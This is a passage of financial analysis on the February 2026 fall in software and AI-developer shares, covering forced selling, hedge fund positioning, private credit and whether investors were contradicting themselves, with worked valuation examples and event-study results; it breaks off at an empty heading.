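Microsoft was the fund's largest holding, at 9.7% on 5 February, according to *Beaten-Down Software ETF Approaches Key Support Level* (2026). But the fund had only about $6 billion in assets, so its Microsoft shares were worth roughly $580 million, while the whole company was worth about $2.9 trillion. Investors had withdrawn a net $326 million from the fund since the start of the year. Microsoft's portion of that was about $32 million, far too little to noticeably affect its share price.

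Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)* (2026) does not list Alphabet, Amazon or Meta among the fund's twelve largest holdings. Companies of their size would be near the top if the fund held them, so selling the fund could not directly lower their share prices.

*The Claude Crash* (2026) reports that investors traded more of the fund's shares on 3 February than on any other day in its 25 years. Much of that trading would have passed fund shares from one investor to another without any Microsoft shares being bought or sold. *IGV's $1.5 Billion Inflow Signals Renewed Software Optimism* (Sanyal, 2026) reports that $1.5 billion flowed into the fund over the next two days, its second-highest two-day inflow on record. Withdrawals therefore can't explain the 6.7% fall in the fund's price over those two days. The inflow doesn't prove that investors were optimistic, because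 trading firms also create fund shares to lend to people who want to bet against the fund.

According to Dubach, a JPMorgan analyst named Murphy described trading firms selling baskets of shares, funds that use borrowed money automatically cutting their holdings, and a shortage of buyers. Dubach gives no amounts.

Selling could also have spread from Microsoft to software shares. Microsoft fell 10% on 29 January and, given its weight in the software fund, accounted for about one percentage point of the fund's 4.9% fall that day.

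Larger baskets of shares hold all four listed AI developers. *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) reports heavy demand for insurance against a 10% drop in a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100. This insurance cost more, relative to bets on a rally, than at any time since March 2020. A bank that sells such insurance usually protects itself by selling the index, so an investor who buys it because they are nervous about Salesforce can end up pushing down Alphabet's shares.

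On 3 February more S&P 500 shares rose than fell, whereas nearly all would have fallen if investors had mainly been selling whole indexes. Palantir's shares, which made up 8.3% of the software fund, also rose. Over the whole of February, index funds and exchange-traded funds bought a net $25.06 billion of shares, more than in January (Scheid, 2026). Investors may have sold baskets of technology shares, but they were not selling shares across the whole market.

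### Hedge funds and borrowed money

Many hedge funds invest borrowed money as well as their clients', so losses on some shares can force them to sell others. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $200 million, and owns shares worth $300 million, including $60 million in software companies and $60 million in AI developers. Its lenders let it hold shares worth up to three times its own money. If the software shares fall by 20%, the fund loses $12 million. It then has $88 million of its own and shares worth $288 million, but may hold only $264 million, so it has to sell $24 million. If it sells the same proportion of each holding, $5 million of that will be shares in AI developers.

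Hedge funds' positions gave reason to worry about this. Goldman Sachs (2026), which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, reported that its clients' total bets at the end of 2025 were larger relative to their own money than ever before. The "Magnificent 7", which are the four developers, Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, accounted for about 19% of these clients' net position in US shares (the value of the shares they own minus the value of those they have bet against).

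To bet against a share, or short it, a fund borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. A fund that has to shrink all its bets therefore sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. If many funds had been doing this, there would have been strong demand for shares in the software companies they had bet against most.

Hedge funds were adding to their bets against software shares. Kumaresan's *AI Fear Trade?* (2026) reports that short sales by Goldman Sachs clients outpaced purchases by about two to one between 30 January and 5 February, and that shorting of individual shares was the heaviest since 2016. Reuters' *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (2026) reports that hedge funds' short positions in software were still as large as they had ever been on 26 February.

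They also had little left to lose on software shares. Goyder puts software at a record low of 4.2% of their net position in early February, down from 7% at the start of the year and a peak of 17.7%.

Short sellers made about $24 billion on software stocks in the first weeks of 2026, while the companies lost about $1 trillion in value, according to CNBC's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026). A short seller gains whatever the owner of the same share loses, so these figures suggest that short sellers had bet against only about 2.4% of the industry's value. Sales by a small group can still move prices when few people want to buy, but the profit doesn't show that short sellers caused the fall. Chessum's *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (2026) found that the share of the sector out on loan, mostly to short sellers, had been rising since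 September, before the plugins were released.

Some short sellers bet directly against the developers. By early February, short positions in Microsoft were up about 20% for the year, and those in Amazon were rising too, according to Wealth Professional's *AI scare turns software into hedge funds’ US$24 billion profit machine*. A fund might short Microsoft to protect against losses on other software shares, or simply because it expects Microsoft to fall. Leon Gross of S3 Partners, which compiled the figures, called the selling "a software-specific phenomenon" and said the Magnificent 7 were essentially unchanged.

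Scheid's figures, by contrast, show that hedge funds bought a net $8.01 billion of shares in February, mostly in technology. The two accounts may differ because Goldman sees only its own clients and described only one week of the month. Funds could also have bought some technology shares while shorting others.

Broader selling came later, in the week to 19 February, when hedge funds sold shares worldwide at the fastest rate since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek. Even then, they bought shares in energy, health care and household goods, and they increased their short selling. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reports that in November 2025 they sold as many AI shares in five trading days as they had bought, on balance, since the start of that year. There is no record of selling on that scale in early February.

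In May, hedge funds had less of their money in software than at any time since 2019, even though they were borrowing heavily again, according to Fortune (2026). They were moving into chipmakers. Forced sellers usually stop once they have paid down their debts, so by then, at least, the funds were avoiding software by choice.

### Selling what is easiest to sell

An investor who needs cash quickly may not want to sell shares that have just collapsed. It is easier to sell something that still fetches a good price and has many buyers, such as gold or shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

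Gold fell 3.2% on 12 February, and HSBC analyst James Steel told City AM that the fall in shares had "triggered gold liquidation to raise cash". This is the clearest statement from the time that losses on shares made investors sell something unrelated. If investors were selling gold to raise cash, they may well have been selling Amazon shares too.

However, US government bonds are even easier to sell, and investors were buying them. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped to 4.10%, its lowest of the year. That looks more like a search for safety than a general shortage of cash. Steel was also describing 12 February, more than a week after the first large falls.

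Profit-taking doesn't explain the falls on 3 February well either. Alphabet's shares had gained far more in 2025 than those of the other three developers, so its shareholders had the most profit to take, but its shares fell the least that day.

Traders described investors rushing to sell rather than being forced to. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies called it "'get me out' style selling" in Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’*. Olson thought many investors used the plugin as an opportunity to sell shares they were already nervous about. Both descriptions suggest that sellers had doubts about the shares, even if they hadn't looked closely at the plugin.

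### Private lenders

Software companies had borrowed heavily from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, puts these loans at over $500 billion at the end of 2025, or 19% of the funds' direct lending. In 2015 they totalled almost $8 billion.

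Investors who fear for software companies also have reason to fear for their lenders, because a company that loses customers to AI may be unable to repay its loans. On 3 February, shares in Blue Owl Capital, a large private lender, fell as much as 13% during trading. *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*, by Easton, Ren and Reinicke, reports that Ares, KKR and TPG, which manage private loans and other investments, each fell more than 10% at some point that day. Blue Owl's shares had now fallen for nine trading days in a row, so their decline must have started on 22 January, eight days before Anthropic released the plugins.

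The evidence that software loans drove these falls is mixed. CAIA's *Chronicles of an Allocator* cites BIS figures on business development companies, funds that make private loans and often have listed shares. These companies' shares fell about 10% on average between October and February, and those with more software lending did about five percentage points worse than the rest. But *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS study from July, found that shareholders had not priced software lending differently and that the loans were so far unaffected. Investors may have become less worried by then, or the earlier gap may have had another cause.

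The borrowers were not about to run out of money either. Wealth Professional cites a banker who said software companies were not drawing on their emergency credit lines. Octus calculates that 35% of the software debt is not due until 2028 and 2029.

Trouble at the lenders would lower Amazon's share price only if investors in the credit funds sold other shares to cover their losses, or if the funds charged more for lending to data centres. The second is possible because private credit funds had also been lending more to large US technology companies and AI firms, as BIS notes. Higher borrowing costs would hurt Oracle first, since the four developers relied much less on borrowing. Software loans are therefore a weak explanation for Amazon's fall, though a reasonable one for Blue Owl's.

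### Other news in the same weeks

Some of the developers' losses may have had nothing to do with software. Cisco warned that memory chips, which go into every AI server, were getting more expensive. Higher prices mean Amazon gets less computing power for its $200 billion. But investors didn't react to the warning until 12 February, and Amazon's shares fell only about $5 that day and the next, out of a total fall of $44 between 3 and 13 February.

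Jason Borbora-Sheen of the investment firm Ninety One told City AM that some investors might be cutting risk ahead of the inflation figures due on 13 February. High inflation would have made interest rate cuts less likely, which hurts companies whose profits lie far in the future. The figures were better than forecast, so anyone who had sold for that reason could buy back. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta still slipped that day.

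The move into other industries began earlier and fits the dates better. *The Claude Crash* reports that by early February, shares in energy, materials and household goods companies were each up more than 11% for the year. According to Wealth Professional, investors were moving into businesses that benefit more directly from economic growth. An investor could sell Amazon shares to buy shares in an oil company without thinking any less of Amazon.

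This also helps explain why the S&P 500 barely moved. According to Pepperstone, energy, materials and household goods made up only about 10% of the index, while the eight largest companies, all technology-related, made up just over a third. An 11% rise in those three sectors cancels out a fall of about 3% in the eight largest companies.

MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) found that, in developed countries, shares in companies with high growth, high profitability or improving analyst forecasts did unusually badly at the start of the year. Investors who sold shares of this kind would have sold the AI developers among them, though worry about AI could itself have been the reason for selling.

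### How much of the fall this could explain

If a share falls only because some investors are forced to sell, its price should recover once they finish, since others can buy it for less than they think it is worth. The rebound after 5 February therefore roughly measures how much of the fall came from forced selling.

By 10 February Microsoft had regained about two-thirds of what it lost in the three days after 2 February, while the other three developers had regained little or nothing. Forced or basket selling could explain the part Microsoft regained, which is about a quarter of what it lost between 28 January and mid-February. By this measure, such selling explains a fair amount of Microsoft's fall in the week after the plugins' release, but little of the other three companies' losses.

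A rebound can overstate or understate forced selling. Microsoft's shares may have recovered because investors decided they had overreacted to the plugins, in which case the fall did reflect their opinion of Microsoft. Forced selling may also have hit Alphabet and Amazon, with news of their spending plans hiding any recovery. Investors who moved money into energy shares might not move it back for months, so the rebound doesn't show how much they moved.

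Better data on who sold would only partly explain why they sold. An exchange records the price and size of a trade but not the reason for it, and Goldman's figures cover only its own clients. A fund manager who had lost money on Salesforce and also disliked Amazon's $200 billion plan might sell Amazon shares for both reasons, without necessarily knowing how many were sold for each.

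## Can investors fear both that AI works and that it will not pay?

Selling Salesforce because AI was too good and selling Amazon because AI would not earn back its cost seems contradictory. In February 2026, several commentators accused the whole market of this contradiction.

### The charge of contradiction

In a note on 3 February, the day RELX and Thomson Reuters shares fell sharply, Vivek Arya of Bank of America argued that investors were assuming both that AI spending would collapse because it earned too little and that businesses would adopt AI so widely that existing software became obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," the note said, according to *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense, BofA says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If AI is good enough to replace software, people will use it heavily, and someone will have to buy the computers to run it. AI would hardly threaten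 software companies such as Salesforce if its returns were so poor that companies stopped buying those computers.

Arya, writing about chipmakers, used "internally inconsistent" to describe how falling software shares were dragging down chip shares, which he considered cheap relative to their expected growth.

Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management business, applied the argument to worries about AI in general. Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted her as saying, "Those two things can't be true at the same time."

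Albergotti (2026), in *Wall Street still doesn't understand AI*, called it "completely irrational" for investors to sell both software companies and Amazon, a listed AI developer. They sold the software companies because Anthropic's plugins looked so capable. Two days later they sold Amazon, which had built an enormous computer for Anthropic's models, because it planned to build more data centres for such models.

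Investors can hold both fears without contradicting themselves, because AI could work without being profitable for the companies that build it. Some defenders of investors, such as Alberto Romero of the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thought the market was behaving rationally but still agreed that Arya had found a contradiction.

### Who keeps the benefit

Suppose ten companies offer equally good assistants for reviewing contracts. They will undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the assistant. Lawyers get a cheap service and the older software vendors lose customers, but none of the ten makes much profit.

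In his 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US businesses kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for separate industries and again found that innovators kept very little. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the NBER's summary of the 2004 paper, suggests that investors may have overpaid for internet shares in the 1990s because they overestimated how much innovators could keep.

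Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century, so it may not hold for four particular companies. Microsoft and Google kept very large profits from Windows and internet search for decades. A small share of an enormous benefit can also be a lot of money. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that AI profits will match AI's usefulness, but investors could have had that doubt in any month.

Some news from February suggested that competition was getting harder. Google and OpenAI said that Chinese developers were trying to copy their models by distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). Anthropic made a similar complaint. Evans (2026) suggested in his newsletter of 1 March that such copying helps explain why Chinese models were so good without comparable spending on data centres. If a rival can cheaply copy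 most of a model's abilities, the company that paid to develop the model can't charge much extra for them.

The economist Ed Yardeni thought AI could also make earlier AI worthless. In a note quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that AI can write the code for better AI, so both models and chips were becoming obsolete faster. In the earlier example, servers that last three years instead of five have to bring in 31 a year instead of 20. If Yardeni is right, rapid progress in AI is itself a reason to value a developer's existing equipment and models less.

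AI profits may also replace profits that shareholders already have. Analysts expected earnings per share worldwide to grow by 17% a year for five years, which would more than double them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says*). Bank of America's European strategists pointed out that this forecast assumed AI would add new profits without destroying existing ones. That could happen within Microsoft, for example, if customers spent more on Azure and less on Office.

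### Spending because rivals spend

A developer may have to spend heavily even if the spending makes its shareholders poorer. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each worth 100 and are each deciding whether to build a huge data centre. The numbers are invented and include the cost of building.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A is worth 100, B 100 | A is worth 60, B 130 |
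| A builds | A is worth 130, B 60 | A is worth 85, B 85 |

A is better off building whatever B does. It ends up worth 130 instead of 100 if B holds back, and 85 instead of 60 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build, and each ends up worth 85 instead of the 100 it would be worth if neither built. Their customers get twice the computing power and probably lower prices. A shareholder can therefore think that AI is useful, that the managers are right to build, and that the shares should cost less.

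Some evidence suggests that developers felt this pressure. Gil Luria had said that Amazon must spend just to stay in the race. In May, a Fortune headline quoted Goldman Sachs as finding that "FOMO", the fear of missing out, was "a stronger incentive than poor stock performance". But a race that investors already know about lowers share prices further only if it turns out to be more expensive than they expected, as it did when Alphabet and Amazon gave their forecasts.

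Many investors had believed for months that AI was useful but too expensive. Bloomberg's *Companies Overpaying for AI Add to Bubble Risks* (2025) reported that more than two-thirds of 149 people polled expected AI to keep lifting company results, and about as many said the returns did not justify the spending. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third held both opinions.

### Losing now and earning later

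Benedict Evans thought both worries could be true. One reason is timing, since a software company can lose revenue next year while a developer waits five years for its data centres to pay off. Anthony Saglimbene of Ameriprise told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had been content for the payback to come at some point, but now wanted to know when.

Delay alone can lower a share price substantially. At a discount rate of 8%, delaying every future payment by three years reduces its value today by 21%, even if the payments stay the same size.

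Anything that delays the developers' income should also protect the threatened firms. If a bank takes years to replace its software, it also takes years to start paying for the replacement. According to another article in Fortune (2026), a JPMorgan strategist told clients that the worst disruption was unlikely within three to six months, because companies had multiyear contracts and found it hard to switch. That is reassuring for Salesforce in the short run, but it also means fewer of its customers will soon be paying for AI agents instead.

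AI can still disrupt software firms before its developers profit if customers use it as a bargaining tool. Suppose a company pays $100 for software and finds that an AI tool could do the job for $60. It tells its vendor, which cuts the price to $70 to keep the customer. The vendor has lost $30 and the AI company has earned nothing. Evans reported that few serious people expected AI to replace business software, but many thought it could cut the industry's profit margins, which would be enough for the timing argument.

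Economists were also unsure whether successful AI would hurt the threatened firms. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance experts on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the share values of companies with many office workers. The responses were 61% uncertain, 29% disagreeing and 10% agreeing, weighted by the experts' confidence. Anil Kashyap, a panellist, doubted that large organisations could change as fast as the gloomiest forecasts required.

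### An example with three futures

Suppose investors think AI could turn out in one of three ways, and value a threatened firm and a listed AI developer in each:

| Future | Threatened firm | Developer | Chance before the news | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is weak | 100 | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| AI is strong and profitable | 50 | 160 | 40% | 25% |
| AI is strong, but competition removes the profits | 50 | 70 | 10% | 35% |

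Ignoring any extra reward for risk, each company's shares are worth the average of its three values, weighted by their chances:

- Threatened firm before: 0.50 × 100 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.10 × 50 = **75**
- Threatened firm after: 0.40 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.35 × 50 = **70**
- Developer before: 0.50 × 60 + 0.40 × 160 + 0.10 × 70 = **101**
- Developer after: 0.40 × 60 + 0.25 × 160 + 0.35 × 70 = **88.5**

The threatened firm loses 7% because the chance that AI is strong has risen from 50% to 60%. The developer loses 12% because the chance that it makes large profits from AI has fallen from 40% to 25%. Investors can consistently become more confident in AI while becoming less confident that its developer will make large profits from it.

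Wang's argument would be right if there were only two possible futures, one in which AI is weak and one in which it is strong and profitable. News that made strong AI more likely would then move the two firms' share prices in opposite directions. If the chance of strong AI rose from 50% to 60%, the threatened firm's shares would fall from 75 to 70 and the developer's would rise from 110 to 120.

With three possible futures, a small change in their probabilities can lower the shares of both the developer and the threatened firms. If the chance that AI is weak drops by ten percentage points, the developer's shares fall as long as the chance of large profits drops by more than about one point.

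If investors instead put the chances at 20%, 35% and 45%, the threatened firm loses 20% and the developer only 1.5%. That is similar to 3 February, when RELX fell 14% and Alphabet 1.2%. The example shows only that investors could have sold both groups without contradicting themselves. It isn't evidence of what they were thinking, because other chances would make it match almost any pair of falls.

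On 6 February software shares rose while Amazon's fell. Investors who had become less impressed by AI would have bought software shares and sold Amazon's, so these moves can be explained without a future in which AI works but does not pay.

### What would still be inconsistent

Some pairs of prices are inconsistent, whatever probabilities investors assign to strong and weak AI. Suppose the threatened firm in the example trades at 52 and the developer at 62. The first price implies that investors are 96% sure AI is strong, which would make the developer worth at least 69.60. The second implies that they are at least 80% sure AI is weak. The same test isn't possible for RELX and Amazon, because nobody knows what either would be worth in each future.

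A single analyst can also make inconsistent assumptions, for example by valuing Salesforce as if agents will replace half its users within two years and Amazon as if businesses will hardly pay for agents.

Different investors can hold each of these views without anyone contradicting themselves. One might sell Salesforce because they think AI is good enough to threaten its business, while another sells Amazon because they think AI is overrated. But that doesn't easily explain why both shares fall. The investor who sold Salesforce thinks AI works, so they should want to buy Amazon unless they also doubt its profits or are short of money.

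Arya's argument is stronger for chipmakers than for developers. Competition that destroys developers' profits may not hurt Nvidia, because the developers all still need chips. Suppose a chipmaker is worth 60 if AI is weak, 150 if AI is strong and profitable for developers, and 130 if it is strong but unprofitable for them. The same change in probabilities that lowered the developer's value by 12% raises the chipmaker's value from 103 to 107.

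The result depends on whether the developers keep buying. If they cut their orders once their profits disappear, the chipmaker might be worth only 90 in the third future, and its value falls from 99 to 93. Chip investors had also paid in advance for years of fast growth, as Lichtenberg replied to Arya, so even a modest slowdown could lower the share price. Nvidia's 7.9% rise the day after Amazon's forecast fits Arya's view. But seventeen days after his note, Bank of America's own European strategists recommended holding fewer chip shares than usual because spending might disappoint.

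### When success makes every share riskier

Shares in both groups can also fall because investors discount future profits more heavily. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how good news about a technology could lead them to do so. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) applies that argument to AI shares.

The model has a large "old economy" and a very small "new economy" that tries out a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology will raise productivity, or whether it will lower it. Investors watch the new economy's results to find out. If the results are good enough, the old economy adopts the technology too, and can't reverse the decision.

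While only a few small companies use the technology, its failure would do little harm to someone who owns shares in many companies. As wide adoption becomes likely, everyone's income starts to depend on the technology, and spreading money across many companies no longer gives much protection. Investors then demand a higher return on all shares, so prices fall.

The old companies lose value almost throughout, because the extra risk arrives before they benefit from the technology. The new companies gain at first, because good results raise their expected profits. Later the growing risk outweighs those profits, and their shares fall further than the old companies' do.

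The short formula for a share price, cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and expected growth, can show the final stage. An old company and a new company each have a cash flow of 100, a discount rate of 8% and expected growth of 4%, so each is worth 2,500. The old company's discount rate then rises to 8.5%, and its value falls by 11% to 100 / (0.085 − 0.04), or 2,222. The new company's expected growth improves to 4.5%, but its discount rate rises to 9.5%, so its value falls by 20% to 100 / (0.095 − 0.045), or 2,000, despite the better forecast.

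Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with two historical episodes. The Nasdaq index, their stand-in for new companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and lost all the gain by October 2002. Older companies' shares rose and fell much less. Between June 1853 and October 1857, US railway shares fell 58% and other shares 34%, while railways were becoming the country's main form of transport.

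The pattern in February 2026 differed from the model's. The developers most closely resemble the model's new companies, but most of them fell far less than the threatened firms on 3 February. A rise in risk across the economy should have lowered nearly all shares, but more S&P 500 companies rose than fell that day. In the model, the fall from peak to bottom takes five years on average, and only 5% of cases take 1.7 years or less.

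The model also leaves out much of what worried investors. Its companies don't take customers from each other, and Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that it can't explain heavy investment in a new technology.

The theory is disputed. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) argue that, under the original paper's main settings, share prices rise and then fall only if companies must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. They also looked in the dot-com data for the pattern that would distinguish this mechanism from others and did not find it. Pástor and Veronesi had reported a slightly weaker rise and fall when companies could choose the date, but their averages covered only simulations in which adoption came eight to ten years after the start. Their theory shows that AI's success could lower developers' share prices, but it is a poor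 explanation for these falls.

### Was it fear of a bubble?

City AM reported in its headline that the selling had revived fears of an AI bubble. Bloomberg's Ford and Reinicke, however, wrote that the software rout was "triggered not by fears of a bubble" but by concern that AI would take over the companies' business.

The two accounts describe different shares at different times. Ford and Reinicke wrote about software shares on the morning of 5 February, before Amazon's forecast. City AM wrote about technology shares in general eight days later, by which time the developers' spending had become a much larger concern.

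"Bubble" can also mean either that investors are paying too much for AI shares or that companies are building more data centres than they will ever need. *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?*, from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, calls these "logically separate claims". Amazon could waste $200 billion without its shares being overpriced, if their price already allowed for the waste, and a company could invest wisely and still have overpriced shares.

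RELX's fall fits neither meaning. RELX was not building vast data centres, and investors sold its shares because they thought AI would work. City AM ends by saying that AI's threat to other companies had reignited bubble fears, but doesn't explain why. The competition argument would connect the threat to the fears, because if AI becomes cheap and plentiful enough to ruin RELX, it may also be too cheap to pay for Amazon's data centres.

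Amazon's fall fits the fear of overbuilding better. According to Lichtenberg's article of 20 February, fund managers in a Bank of America survey said on balance, for the first time in the survey's history, that companies were investing too much.

Whether AI shares were overpriced depended on how analysts measured it:

- Jeremy Grantham's investment firm GMO calls an asset a bubble when its price is two standard deviations, an unusually large distance, above its long-term trend. By that measure the US market had been in a bubble for a long time, wrote Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, on 28 January.
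- Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management told Fortune (2026) a few days later that there was no AI bubble, because companies were not rushing to sell new shares. His other three warning signs were already present. By November, SpaceX and Anthropic had made the two largest stock market debuts in history, so his remaining objection was much weaker.
- The Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever noted in late February that technology companies cost about the same relative to expected profits as makers of household goods. Walmart was more expensive than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. He wondered whether investors had instead created an "AI doom bubble".

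According to Rogelberg (2026), John Higgins of Capital Economics thought by March that the bubble in AI share prices had already burst, and was more worried that AI companies' rapidly growing earnings might not last. That worry matters for Arya's claim that chip shares were cheap. If developers are overbuilding, chipmakers' profits are temporarily too high, and shares that look cheap relative to them may still be expensive.

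### Comparisons with the dot-com crash

The internet boom is the best historical answer to Wang. The technology succeeded, but many of its investors lost their money. By October 2002 the Nasdaq index had fallen back to its 1996 level, even though more people than ever were using the internet. Pástor and Veronesi noted in 2009 that billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused. The internet also took much of newspapers' business, so it could ruin an older industry without making its builders rich.

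Evans, who joined an investment bank in 1999, remembered the same bad news lowering share prices twice, six weeks apart, because frightened investors had stopped asking whether prices already reflected it. He thought February 2026 had elements of both a bubble and a crash. According to Wittenstein and Vlastelica, investors were so nervous that they sold logistics shares after an announcement by a tiny former karaoke company.

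According to Evans, few investors around 2000 thought the internet was about to destroy other industries, whereas in 2026 many thought AI would make whole groups of companies' products unnecessary. The dot-com crash is therefore a better guide to the fall in Amazon's shares than to the fall in RELX's.

The developers were also much stronger businesses than the typical internet company of 1999. *Software selloff giving you déjà vu?* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs, who noted in October 2025 that the most extravagantly priced companies then had no revenue, while most of the largest technology companies now had plenty of free cash flow and were buying back shares. By February part of that argument was out of date, because Amazon's free cash flow had shrunk and Meta had stopped its buybacks.

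Share prices were also lower, relative to profits or dividends, than in 2000. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* cites an October 2025 Goldman Sachs estimate that investors were counting on implausibly fast dividend growth, though not as fast as at the dot-com peak. A year later, the S&P 500 traded at 19 times its companies' expected profits.

Pringle also reports a comparison with 2000 by Henry Allen of Deutsche Bank. By 6 February 2026, software shares in the S&P 500 had lost nearly 30% since October, but the whole index was only 2.6% below its record because investors had moved into other industries. In 2000, technology shares began falling in March, but investors bought health care, utilities and household goods, and in September the S&P 500 was within one percentage point of its record. It still ended that year down more than 10%. The steady index in February 2026 therefore did not prove that the trouble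 would stay within technology. The S&P 500 went on to set a new record that October, which it had failed to do by the same stage in 2000.

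## Whether the two groups fall together when other AI news arrives

If a capable new AI tool normally lowers the share prices of both threatened firms and listed AI developers, the two groups should also have fallen together after other AI releases. Economists usually test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's return around a dated event with the return it would probably have had without the event.

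### How an event study works

The economist takes a period of earlier trading, often most of a year, and estimates how a share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and beta is how many per cent the share moves when the market moves 1%. On the day of the event:

**abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)**

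The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. The economist then compares it with how much the share's return differs from its predicted return on ordinary days.

On 3 February 2026 the S&P 500 fell 0.84%. Suppose each of the four developers has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2, so that the predicted return is −1.01%:

| | Actual return | Abnormal return |
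|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −2.87% | −1.86% |
| Meta | −2.08% | −1.07% |
| Amazon | −1.79% | −0.78% |
| Alphabet | −1.22% | −0.21% |

If shares like these often differ from the prediction by 1.5% on a day without news, none of the developers' four falls is unusual. RELX's 14% fall would be unusual under any reasonable assumptions. A statistical test of that day would therefore find a clear fall among the threatened firms and at most weak evidence of one among the developers.

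The developers lost more over the following days, but a longer window also includes other news. A two-day window starting with the plugins' release on Friday 30 January ends on Monday, before the falls of 3 February. A six-day window, ending on 6 February, includes those falls, but also Alphabet's and Amazon's results and the release of a new Claude model. Ordinary variation also grows with the length of the window, from 1.5% for one day to about 3.7% for six. Starting the window on 3 February avoids some of these problems, but the only reason to choose that date is that prices fell then.

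The market return is also a poor benchmark here. The largest technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, so when they fall, the index falls too, and subtracting its return removes part of the drop being measured.

### Twenty-nine model releases

Averaging over many events helps because unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) does this with data from the AI marketplace OpenRouter, covering 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from January 2024 to April 2026.

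The researchers combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of AI use. They then used 13 weeks of data to estimate how each US company's shares moved with that measure, after allowing for the market. A company has high exposure if its shares do unusually well in weeks when AI use grows quickly. Each week they sorted companies by exposure into five groups of about 680 and compared the most exposed group with the least exposed.

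The table shows the average lead of the most exposed group from the day of a model's release to the fifth trading day after it. The "leading developers" are Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The number in brackets is the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Adjustment | 29 releases by leading developers | 36 releases by others |
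|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Market, company size and cheapness | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| The above plus profitability, investment and recent price trend | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The lead after major releases is positive in every row, but with the fullest adjustment its plausible range runs from slightly below zero to almost 2%. The most exposed shares had also started to pull ahead before the release day, perhaps because investors anticipated some releases or because the shares were rising for other reasons.

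Releases account for only part of the pattern. When Borri and colleagues left out every week with a major release, the most exposed group still gained 0.34 percentage points a week more than the least exposed.

These results are only indirect evidence about Microsoft or Amazon, because a company can have high exposure to AI use without building AI. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500. Retailers had high exposure on average, while the average for the high-technology industry was close to zero. AMD, which makes AI chips, was among the companies with the most negative exposure. The estimates for any single company are also bound to be noisy, because each is based on 13 weekly returns.

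AppLovin also shows how badly the measure fits February, when its shares fell by almost a fifth in one day of selling over AI.

A lead of 1.73% doesn't show whether either group rose or fell. The most exposed shares could have gained 1% while the least exposed lost 0.73%, or they could have lost 1% while the others lost 2.73%. The study therefore can't rule out that both groups often fall after a release, but it suggests that investors usually distinguish between companies when a new model appears.

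The list of 29 releases includes the Claude model released on 5 February but not the plugins, which were a new product built on an existing model. Including them would have had little effect on the average because they were only one event.

### A study of Anthropic's announcements

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) looks at Anthropic specifically. It covers 31 companies in three groups: eight that maintain or modernise old computer systems, such as IBM and Accenture; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems; and seven software and infrastructure companies.

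The clearest result comes from late February, after Anthropic said its AI could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. IBM's shares had their steepest one-day fall since 2000. Over the three trading days around 24 February, the eight service companies did on average 6.4% worse than predicted, and the banks and other COBOL users did 2.6% worse. The banks' loss is a little odd, since cheaper modernisation should save them money.

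The result depends heavily on the dates. If the count starts on 24 February, the service companies' loss shrinks from 6.4% to 0.9%, so nearly all of it came on the previous trading day.

Gong's other two events are an Anthropic webinar on 27 January and a report on jobs on 5 March. None of the windows includes 3 February. Even if one did, a joint fall would have been hard to detect, because the study's benchmark was the third group, made up of Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake. This group combines two listed AI developers with several threatened firms. If all seven had fallen by 5%, the benchmark would also have fallen by 5%, and their average abnormal return would have been zero.

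### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

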